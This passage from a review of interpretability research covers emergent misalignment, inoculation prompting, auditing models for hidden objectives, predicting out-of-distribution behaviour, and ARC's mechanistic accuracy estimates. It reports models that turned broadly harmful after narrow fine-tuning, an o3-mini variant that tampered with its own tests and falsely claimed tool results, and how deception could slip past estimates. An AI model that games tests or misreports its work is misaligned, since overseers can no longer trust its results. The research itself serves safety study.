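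Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from similar examples, and that calling it an evil persona is misleading. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the training prompts. The smaller this distance, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. When they instead instructed models to act evil, the average correlation was −0.08.

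The correlations behind the average of −0.08 varied a lot. For Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning on insecure code, so the test did not distinguish the two in that model. The correlations are also for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the correlation was strongest. They would probably be weaker for individual prompts. Distance was also not a useful guide when Li and colleagues only paraphrased a question or added random tokens to it, even though these changes often made the answers more or less harmful.

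A persona account is consistent with much of this if some prompts bring out the persona more than others. The distance results are stronger evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model to a new character. The models seem to learn something between the two rules at the start of this section, a disposition that extends well beyond the training topic but weakens with distance from it.

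Researchers also dispute how easily the lesson can be unlearned. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model trained on risky financial advice. Training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky advice did not bring the misalignment back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, risky advice misaligned the model again. The model's apparent resistance had depended on a superficial difference between the two data sets, which is a reason to check other studies of realignment for such differences.

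### The same examples with a different instruction

In October 2025, two groups described inoculation prompting, which changes what a model learns from bad examples without changing the answers in them. Researchers request the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and leave the request out when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tried this on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to answer in Spanish and in capitals. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to answer in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

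Tan and colleagues then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three data sets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes. Misalignment fell sharply in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The wording had to describe what was wrong with the data. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that said only that users often ask for code did not. They think the security-course version of the original experiment worked in the same way, by giving the model a reason for the flaws.

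Their explanation is that an instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training has less to change. In the toy model, suppose the instruction alone already makes medical answers 0.9 harmful. Only 0.1 remains to be learned, and gradient descent stops at g = 0.03 and m = 0.01. Once the instruction is removed, harmfulness on other topics is 0.09 instead of 0.9. The toy model also predicts that the narrow behaviour will hardly appear without the instruction, but it still did in Tan and colleagues' models. They suggest this is because the instruction described general malice rather than the narrow behaviour.

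Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, used instructions that did describe the narrow behaviour. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on cheating solutions to programming problems, which passed the one visible test but failed on other inputs. A model trained with an instruction to write exactly this kind of code cheated less and solved more problems properly than one trained without it.

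They also tested the explanation. In four of five cases, instructions that made the original model misbehave more tended to protect better against learning the behaviour, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth case, the small Qwen model did not cheat under any of the instructions before training, but the instructions still protected it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they work only by making the behaviour less surprising. Small changes in wording could also have a large effect. In a task about flattering users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

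In these experiments, identical answers taught models different rules, so we cannot infer a model's generalisation strategy from the answers in its training data alone. Looking at the prompts as well helps, but how a prompt affects a model depends on the model's earlier training. Tan and colleagues showed this by teaching a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked about as well as the direct instruction about Spanish. A similar attempt with Alice, a character who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect.

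A good score after inoculation can also be misleading. Tan and colleagues could still elicit broad misalignment from inoculated models with other prompts, including one about the security of the model's code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites further work in which models given supposed remedies passed standard tests but misbehaved in particular contexts. Besides the narrow rule and the general one, a model may therefore learn a conditional rule, which is to be harmful in certain contexts that ordinary test questions may never supply.

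### Auditing for a hidden objective

In nearly all of these studies, the researchers knew which bad behaviour they were looking for. Samuel Marks and colleagues set a harder task in their 2025 study *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which teams investigated a model without knowing its problem in advance. Wang and colleagues report that some teams used sparse autoencoders to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

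This is encouraging because the method can find a problem nobody has described to the investigators. But an objective that researchers planted is probably easier to find than one that arose by itself. The team knows there is something to find, and the organisers can confirm whether its answer is right. The team can also trace the objective to particular training data. An objective that arose by itself might have no single source, and a team that found nothing could not tell whether the model was safe or the search had failed.

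Wang and colleagues list similar reasons why their case was easy. A grader could easily detect the misalignment, and suitable test questions already existed. Fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the autoencoder still suited the fine-tuned model, and the bad behaviour was likely to be among the largest internal changes. Ordinary training after pretraining is longer and changes many things at once.

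They tested how much their method relies on knowing the behaviour in advance. They ranked features by how much their activation had risen, using only the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 of the 2.1 million features, a list short enough for a person to read through. But they still needed questions that bring out the misbehaviour to confirm that a feature causes it.

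Cheating on programming tasks is closer to an objective that arises by itself. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, that had learned during reinforcement learning to tamper with the tests of its code because the grader did not detect it. By the end of training, it cheated about 80% of the time. It scored zero on the main misalignment questions, but it was more likely than a comparison model to claim results from tools it did not have and to remove safety checks. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of such cheating also scored zero, yet its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model. The feature might therefore give early warning of problems that standard questions miss. But this internal evidence comes from GPT-4o, which was trained on cheating examples that the researchers supplied.

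## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from inside the model

A feature that gives early warning of misbehaviour is useful because it predicts what a model will do on inputs nobody has tried. Ablations and interchange interventions instead test predictions about what happens when researchers change a model's internal states. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that interpretability should also aim to predict behaviour on unseen inputs. By this standard, an account of a model's rule is good if it predicts the model's answers to new inputs, even if the internal pattern used to make the prediction does not help produce those answers.

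### Two rules for parentheses

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to label strings of parentheses true or false. Let o(j) be the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols of a string, c(j) the number of closing ones, and n the string's length. Two rules fit the training data:

- Equal-count: a string is true if o(n) = c(n).
- Nested: a string is true if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

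The rules disagree about the string "())(".

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The sequence has two parentheses of each kind, so the equal-count rule labels it true. The nested rule labels it false, because position 3 closes a parenthesis that was never opened. Li and colleagues call a position j a violation when o(j) is less than c(j), as it is here.

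Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings like "())(", and a model's score was the share of these it labelled false. A model that always follows the nested rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the equal-count rule scores 0%.

The researchers trained 270 models with one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, including zero. They trained 15 models for each combination, using every pairing of five sets of initial weights with three data orders. All models were at least 99% accurate on held-out strings of the kind seen in training.

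### Three clusters

Li and colleagues grouped the models by their answers to the out-of-distribution strings and found the two clusters they expected, plus an unexpected third. The 18 models in the third cluster labelled a string true if its first symbol was an opening parenthesis. They scored about 55% because about 55% of the test strings begin with a closing parenthesis. These models cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones.

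Li and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a circuit that was useful early in training and that the models later learned to override only on familiar strings. All 18 models had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which might otherwise have removed the circuit. Many one-layer models that ended up with the equal-count rule also seemed to pass through a first-symbol stage. This evidence is indirect, since nobody has located the circuit.

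Depth strongly affected which rule a model learned. No one-layer model learned the nested rule, most two-layer models leaned towards it, and three-layer models varied widely. Weight decay did not consistently favour either rule. It favoured the equal-count rule in models with one or three layers and the nested rule in models with two. The number of heads made no detectable difference.

Li and colleagues take the clusters as evidence that a model either follows a rule or does not, with little in between. That describes the one-layer models better than the others. Only 28 of the 270 models scored 90% or more, and only three labelled every test string false, so most of the models that learned nesting learned it approximately.

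### Heads that track violations

Each model gives its answer at a marker after the end of the string. There, every attention head assigns weights to the earlier symbols, which determine how much information it takes from each. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if its weights on violations are all above some threshold and its weights on other positions are all below it, or the reverse. This must hold for at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position.

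Nearly all the hierarchical heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head always attends to the violations. A sign-matching head attends to the violations if the last position is a violation, and to the non-violations otherwise. On "()))", both types attend to the last two symbols. On ")(((", a violation-detecting head attends to the first symbol and a sign-matching head to the other three. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, and 8% had both.

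Models with a hierarchical head tended to follow the nested rule on unfamiliar strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the out-of-distribution test, but only 68% of the models that scored above 50% had one. The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most two-layer models tend to follow the nested rule anyway.

Li and colleagues therefore also compared the heads with other predictors on held-out models. They scored each predictor by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nested model above a randomly chosen model of another kind. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

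| Predictor | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Someone who knows how similar models turned out can predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs better from its training settings than from its internals. Internal evidence is useful when the settings are new, because the settings alone then predict almost nothing.

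The middle row weakens the idea that understanding produced the prediction. The five statistics include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, and none of them involves nesting. Yet a program that had learned from other models how to use these statistics did slightly better than the rule based on violations. The violation rule has the advantage that we can see why it might work, so a researcher could in principle propose it before knowing how any of the models behave.

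### The same test on English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 larger transformers that differed essentially only in their random seeds. These models turn English statements into questions, the task that can be learned with either a linear or a hierarchical rule. The predictive head was in the first three of their six layers. On at least 80% of familiar sentences, it had to put more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary verb just before the model began the question.

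Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Li and colleagues report that 76% of these followed the hierarchical rule, and that 85% of the models that followed the rule had the head. So about 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the rule, compared with about 8 of the 20 without it. Having the head is therefore evidence that a model follows the rule, but far from conclusive. Its AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the general statistics.

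In this task, the familiar sentences alone don't justify the head's name, because the main clause's auxiliary is also the first auxiliary in all of them. A head that looks for the first auxiliary, as the linear rule requires, would attend to the same word. The attention pattern on its own would therefore fit either rule, and the link to the hierarchical rule comes from comparing many models.

### Removing a head can strengthen the rule it predicts

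To test whether the models use these attention patterns, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. A model can still check nesting after this ablation. If an opening parenthesis counts as 1 and a closing one as −1, the average over the first j symbols is negative exactly when position j is a violation. For "())(", the average of the first three symbols is −1/3. Units in one layer can flag the negative averages, and the next layer can average the flags.

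In models with violation-detecting heads, ablating these heads lowered the score on the out-of-distribution strings, as we would expect if they help to apply the nested rule. In models with sign-matching heads, ablating the heads raised the score. The presence of sign-matching heads predicts that a model follows the nested rule, but the models followed it better without them. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern had the same effects, and ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

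A plausible reason for the harm is that sign-matching heads attend away from the evidence that a string is badly nested. Every out-of-distribution string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so its last position is never a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends to positions without violations. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay made the heads more common.

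The reversal appears only when the researchers classify heads by what they do on out-of-distribution strings. The predictions used heads classified on familiar strings, and ablating those tended to lower the out-of-distribution score for both types. The two classifications differ because a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to attending to violations on unfamiliar strings. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed the out-of-distribution score by less than one percentage point on average. The safest conclusion is that a pattern can predict a rule without supporting it, and in the parentheses task it seems to work against the rule.

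Ablation results also failed to carry over from familiar strings to unfamiliar ones. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often changed the out-of-distribution score greatly. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues propose that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but become unreliable on others. A simpler possible explanation is that counting is enough to label every familiar string, so a model could lose its ability to check nesting without making more mistakes on those strings. In either case, researchers who ablate a part only on familiar inputs can miss what it does on others.

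### Features that the model uses

A second study seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether individual answers from Llama 3 8B would be right. Features that affect the answer gave the most reliable predictions.

The five tasks were indirect object identification, judging whether a price lies within a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice questions, and obeying an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. Each task had two out-of-distribution versions that changed the input but not the task, for example by adding typing errors or a distracting answer option.

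Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm that earlier research had proposed for the task. Distributed alignment search first finds where the model stores the algorithm's variable. For indirect object identification, the variable records whether the answer is the first or second name in the prompt. If the model uses this algorithm to answer a new prompt about Mary and John with "Mary", the variable records "first".

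1. The researchers take the value of the variable from the model's activations on this prompt.
2. They insert it into a run on another prompt, which the model is known to answer correctly. If that prompt names Anna and then Tom, the answer should now be "Anna", whatever it was before.
3. They repeat this with several other prompts. The score is the share of runs that give the predicted answer.

A low score suggests that the model did not use this variable to reach "Mary", so its answer is less likely to be right. Another method, value probing, takes less compute but was usually less accurate. It trains a classifier to read the variable's value and uses the classifier's confidence as the score.

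The table compares counterfactual simulation with two standard approaches. One uses the probability the model gives to its own answer, and the other trains a classifier (a probe) to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt. The numbers are again AUROCs, here the probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one.

| Out-of-distribution change | Model's own probability (best version) | Probe at the last position | Counterfactual simulation |
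|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese poets instead of common US names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices: different currency symbol | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Cities: both worked examples from Suriname | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice: distracting extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Huang and colleagues report that counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten out-of-distribution settings. It did clearly worse than the model's own probability on longer Harry Potter passages, scoring 0.86 against 0.93.

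Its advantage may come partly from the method and partly from the features. Their probe results separate the two, because they trained the same kind of probe on causal features, which affect the answer, and on background features, which do not. The causal features did better in seven of the ten settings, with an average AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.68. They did worse when the indirect object prompts were reworded (0.67 against 0.75), and the other two settings were nearly tied.

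A strong causal effect is not enough for good predictions. Some features in early layers passed interchange interventions almost perfectly but were poor predictors of whether an answer would be right. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these features easily whether its final answer is right or wrong, and that its errors arise later in the computation.

The two studies are compatible because they predict different things from different evidence. Li and colleagues look at a model only on familiar inputs and predict which rule it will follow elsewhere. Huang and colleagues run the model on the new input and use its activations there to judge the answer, so their method can check an answer but not forecast it. A by-product of learning a rule can show which models learned it, as in Li and colleagues' study. But within a single model, a by-product may change on a new input without affecting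 the answer, so it is a poor guide to whether that answer is right.

### An illusion predicted from attention

An account of a model's steps can also predict a specific mistake without any comparison between models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how long earlier lines were, and whether the next word fits. In one prompt, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42. Adding a space and "tin" makes 46, which fits, but a space and "aluminum" makes 51, so the model should start a new line.

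Some of the attention heads involved attend from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads on a wider range of text and found that they sometimes attended to the characters "@@" instead. In lists of code changes, "@@" is used as a divider, and it can make sense to start counting from it. The researchers reasoned that the same characters might disrupt the model's counting in ordinary prose.

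They inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminium without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. To check whether any odd characters would do this, they tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the most likely continuation. A few badly disrupted the prediction, and most of these also looked like code or dividers. Strings that drew more attention from the heads tended to do more damage.

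This is good evidence for the account of the heads, because the prediction was specific and could easily have failed. It was also modest, because the researchers had already seen the heads attend to "@@" in code and were newly predicting only that this would happen in prose and affect the output. They predicted the direction of the effect but not its size, and they found the other disruptive strings by trying them.

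### Realism and instrumentalism

Li and colleagues connect their standard to an old debate in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that the concepts in a successful theory, such as quarks or gravity, refer to things that exist and act on the world. Instrumentalists hold that science aims to predict what we observe, and that a concept is justified if it helps us do so. A realist about a network's mechanisms would require hierarchical heads to carry out the nested rule. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side and treat the heads as traces from which we can infer the rule. They compare this to genetics, where researchers can link red hair to painkiller tolerance although the hair does not affect the tolerance.

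The instrumentalist position is reasonable for predicting outputs. It also avoids much of the dispute over whether an explanation must be unique, because two explanations that make the same predictions are equally good.

The realist question matters when someone wants to change the model. An engineer who strengthened the sign-matching heads to encourage nesting might get less of it. The question also matters for judging when a prediction will stop working. We can't tell from a correlation in one group of models where it will stop holding. The AUROC for the training settings, for example, fell from 0.95 to 0.54. Knowing what a part does can help, as it did with "@@", but it is no guarantee, since parts can function differently on new inputs, as a quarter of the sign-matching heads did.

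### What such predictions require

Li and colleagues' method requires many comparable models, and researchers must already know how some of them behave on unfamiliar inputs. Predicting a rule from the basin a model lies in requires the same. Companies do not train hundreds of copies of their largest language models, and Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less at that scale. Huang and colleagues, and Gurnee and colleagues, each worked with a single model, but they needed a good account of how it did the task.

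Researchers also need to know the rival rules, as they do for behavioural tests. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, illustrate this with an imaginary translation model. In its training data, all the doctors are men and no other men appear. A neuron that is active for doctors could therefore represent the profession or the gender, and only a sentence about a female doctor, or about a man with another job, can show which. Similarly, Li and colleagues discovered the first-symbol rule only by examining answers to out-of-distribution strings. A predictor limited to the two planned rules would have missed it.

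Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards, and that attention patterns fail every one. The results on parentheses and questions suggest that their judgement of attention patterns is too harsh on prediction, at least for small models.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition planned for 2026 that tests predictions of this kind on much larger models. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as different numbers. They must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. For each problem, the organisers write a short program that works out the correct answer to every version. They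 plan about 1,200 combinations of problem and model for training and 240 for the test.

This is close to the standard that Li and colleagues propose, because entrants have to predict behaviour on versions of the problem that the model has not yet attempted. But they do not have to identify the rule the model follows. They may also use the model's output probabilities and other external signals, so an entry could win without any understanding of the model's internals. In early trials on one eight-billion-weight model, where guessing would score 50%, a probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, give or take 7.5 points. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69%, give or take 10. Every type of model in the private test also appears in the public data, so even a high score would not show whether a method works on a new model. The organisers plan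 to publish the final results on 1 December 2026.

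## What a complete explanation of a small network requires

Researchers can predict or control much of a network's behaviour while much of its computation remains unexplained. To know how much is missing, they need a test of whether an explanation is complete. Neither accuracy after ablation nor interchange intervention accuracy can serve as this test, because incompatible explanations can score perfectly on both.

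The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) proposes a stricter test and applies it to very small networks. The centre (ARC) is a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. The AlgZoo collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They have worked hard on a network with 432 weights but have explained only part of it.

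### Explaining a network by estimating its accuracy

Researchers usually measure a network's accuracy by sampling, which means running it on random inputs and counting the right answers. Sampling works on any network but doesn't explain why a particular one succeeds. A mechanistic estimate instead deduces the accuracy from the network's weights. ARC proposes that explaining why a trained network performs well amounts to making such an estimate.

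"Mechanistic" has no precise definition here. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes it as a rule against assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to a network's parts. If two units rise and fall together on 100 inputs, for example, researchers can't assume that they do so in general, and have to show that the correlation follows from the weights. Most evidence from ablations and interchange interventions breaks this rule, because researchers try them on a batch of inputs and expect similar results on others.

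Some mechanistic estimates are worthless. For example, if a network has to choose between ten positions, we could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights. ARC judges the quality of an estimate in two ways.

One way to test a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy is to compare its error with that of sampling, using the same amount of computation. If the true accuracy is p, the typical error after sampling N random inputs is √(p(1−p)/N). For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 1,000 inputs give an error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a mechanistic estimate that uses as much computation as 1,000 runs should be at least this accurate. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* introduced the matching sampling principle in 2025. This is the conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, for any amount of computation,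 if it is given suitable advice about the network. A single estimate may be close by luck, so the researchers average the error over many networks, or over copies of one network with noise added to the weights.

The other way is surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. Learning that something with a 1 in 2ᵏ chance is true counts as k bits. The total includes the surprise of every fact that someone had to check while estimating the network's accuracy, plus any surprise that remains when they learn the actual accuracy. An explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. For instance, if training in effect picked one network out of 2⁴⁰, it used 40 bits.

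An explanation that relies on more coincidences than training could have arranged must have missed a common cause. Suppose someone explains a network's success by listing 1,000 questions with two possible answers each and checking that it gets every one right. This explanation takes 1,000 bits, one per question. If training used only 40 bits, there must be a shorter explanation of why the answers are right.

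### Ten weights and forty bits

*AlgZoo* follows three networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, which update their hidden units after reading each number x:

new activations = ReLU(W_hh · old activations + W_hi · x)

After the network reads the last number, a third matrix turns the activations into a logit for each position. The smallest network has two hidden units and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has ten weights and makes about one mistake in 13,000 pairs.

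The network has so few units that we can write out everything it does. The second position's logit minus the first's should be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and in each wedge this difference equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where both coefficients are positive. In four wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, so the coefficients there have to be almost equal. They differ by about one part in 2,048, and the network fails only when the two inputs are about that close. The pairs it gets wrong fill two slivers with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian, out of 2π for the full circle, so it makes about one error in 13,000.

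This calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate. The surprise comes from the facts that the researchers had to check:

| What they checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges | 4 |
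| That the coefficients match to one part in 2,048 in two wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains afterwards, because the estimate is practically exact. The researchers consider it plausible that training used about 40 bits of optimisation, since it probably had to bring the coefficients in the last two wedges close together. The 40-bit figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, so the claim to full understanding is less exact than it appears in the table.

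The analysis also let them write a perfect version of the network by hand. After the second number, its two hidden units contain ReLU(x₁−x₀) and ReLU(x₀−x₁), the same calculations as in the difference network for XOR.

### Why checking every region fails

An explanation of this kind is close to brute force, because it goes through the wedges one by one, and the number of such regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The 432-weight network has 16 hidden units and reads ten numbers, so each input gives 160 occasions when a unit can be on or off. If just 14 of these could combine freely, they would give 2¹⁴ = 16,384 regions. At 32 bits each, the 432 weights hold only 13,824 bits, and training cannot have used more bits of optimisation than the weights can hold. An explanation that used even one bit per region would therefore be too surprising to count as complete. It would also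 take far more computation than sampling.

The 32-weight network reads three numbers with four hidden units and is 98.5% accurate. It is already too deep for a purely brute-force explanation to be adequate. The researchers found approximate symmetries in it, which let one check cover several similar cases. They made two estimates of its accuracy, using different amounts of compute, and roughly matched sampling. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but they are less sure than they are for the smaller one. They again used their analysis to build a better network by hand, which is 99.99% accurate.

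### Leave-one-out maxima

For the 432-weight network, which is 95.3% accurate, the researchers turned to a more familiar method and looked for features. After rescaling the hidden units, they found five that were largely isolated from the rest. With the weights rounded to whole numbers, these units update as follows, where x is the latest number and everything else on the right is a value from the previous step:

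- unit 2 ← unit 2 + unit 4
- unit 4 ← ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)
- unit 6 ← ReLU(unit 2 − x)
- unit 7 ← ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 − x)
- unit 1 ← ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 + unit 6 − unit 7 − x)

Units 2 and 4 together store the largest number so far (or zero, if every number is negative). Unit 2 contains the maximum before the latest number, and unit 4 contains the amount by which the latest number raised it. The table traces all five units through the sequence 3, 5, 1, 4.

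| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, unit 7 contains the overall maximum minus the latest number, 5 − 4 = 1. Units 6 and 1 do the same calculation but each leaves one number out. Unit 6 omits the second most recent number, which is 1, so the maximum is still 5. Unit 1 omits the third most recent, which is 5, so the maximum drops to 4. These leave-one-out maxima are useful for the task because omitting a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest.

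The researchers extended the idea by building a network with 22 hidden units that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima. It is 99% accurate, but it does not explain the trained network, which has only 16 hidden units and so cannot contain a copy of the design. The other eleven trained units are mostly more densely connected than the five above, and the researchers could not match most of the trained units to units in their own network. Their network also does not explain why the trained one fails on 4.7% of sequences, because it fails on only about 1% itself.

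Rounding the weights also causes errors that can build up, because the network applies the same weights at every step. If a weight of 1 were really 0.98, for example, a stored maximum of 2 would shrink to 1.67 after nine more steps. The researchers did not work out how much these errors affect accuracy, and the errors matter more for the more complicated units.

One reader of the study soon fitted a formula to four of the units, using the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance in what these units receive from the previous step, but only about 95% in some subsets of the data. The reader had not examined ten of the other units and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

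Keane, another reader, sorted the units into groups such as comparators and "wave" neurons. Setting every input except the two largest to zero raised the network's accuracy to 100%, so its mistakes apparently come from interference by the smaller inputs. Keane then worked out which units are active at each step for a given arrangement of the two largest inputs, which makes the steps linear and lets them be combined into one. This is progress towards an estimate, but neither reader had deduced the accuracy from the weights.

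### Proofs and small errors

A proof that a network's accuracy is at least some value would give even more certainty. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed using an understanding of the network's mechanism to shorten such proofs. They tested these "compact proofs" on small transformers that find the largest number in a list.

The longest proof just runs the network on every input. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million. Now suppose we know that the network attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. In a simplified case, we might check that:

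1. each number gets an attention score at least 5 higher than any smaller number, so the largest gets at least 1/(1 + 3e⁻⁵) ≈ 98% of the attention;
2. full attention to a number would put its logit at least 10 above all others;
3. full attention to any other number would favour a wrong answer by at most 20.

The right answer then leads by at least 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4 on every list. These checks compare pairs of numbers, and there are only a few thousand pairs. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing proofs on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees.

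They also found that small errors with no apparent structure are an obstacle, because they add up. Suppose our description of the network above leaves out 100 small contributions to the logits, each either 0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are independent, they will typically add up to about 1, which is harmless. But a proof has to allow for all 100 pointing the wrong way, which adds up to 10, more than the lead of 9.4. The proof then guarantees nothing, even though the description of the mechanism may be almost entirely right. This may partly explain why the proofs that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues wrote for permutation networks failed for about half of the networks.

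A mechanistic estimate does not have to be a proof, so it can treat the 100 leftovers as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Winer writes that many of ARC's methods combine terms that appear uncorrelated. But the estimate can be wrong if the leftovers are related. This is a serious risk for a deceptive network because, as Winer points out, deception would depend on how the components interact and not on any single one. The method therefore needs parts that are simple and that cannot interact in ways the estimate misses, and nobody has shown how to find them in a large trained network.

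### Networks before training

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate the average output of a network with random weights without running it on any inputs. They track the cumulants of the distribution of activations from layer to layer. The first two kinds of cumulant are means and covariances, and higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve.

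For example, a small network might take two independent inputs, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, each has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, so their difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.68. If this difference also followed a bell curve, a second ReLU would give an average output of 0.40 × √0.68 = 0.33. The true average is 0.28. The estimate is wrong because the difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time and so does not follow a bell curve. Averaging the output over about 120 random pairs of inputs would be as accurate as this estimate. In a wide network, each unit adds up many inputs, which brings its distribution closer to a bell curve. Tracking higher cumulants corrects much of the remaining error.

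On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation. They did especially well on rare events. N samples are nearly useless for estimating the probability of an event much rarer than 1 in N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with a similar amount of computation, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in N with an error below 30%.

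The practical reason for this work is that a model may cause a catastrophe too rarely for testing to reveal it. Winer describes a plan to estimate how often this would happen and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. But the present method relies on the weights being random. Training can make specific higher-order patterns important, and the method would need advice about which ones to follow. The researchers hope to update this advice at each step of training, which they expect to be much harder than their work so far.

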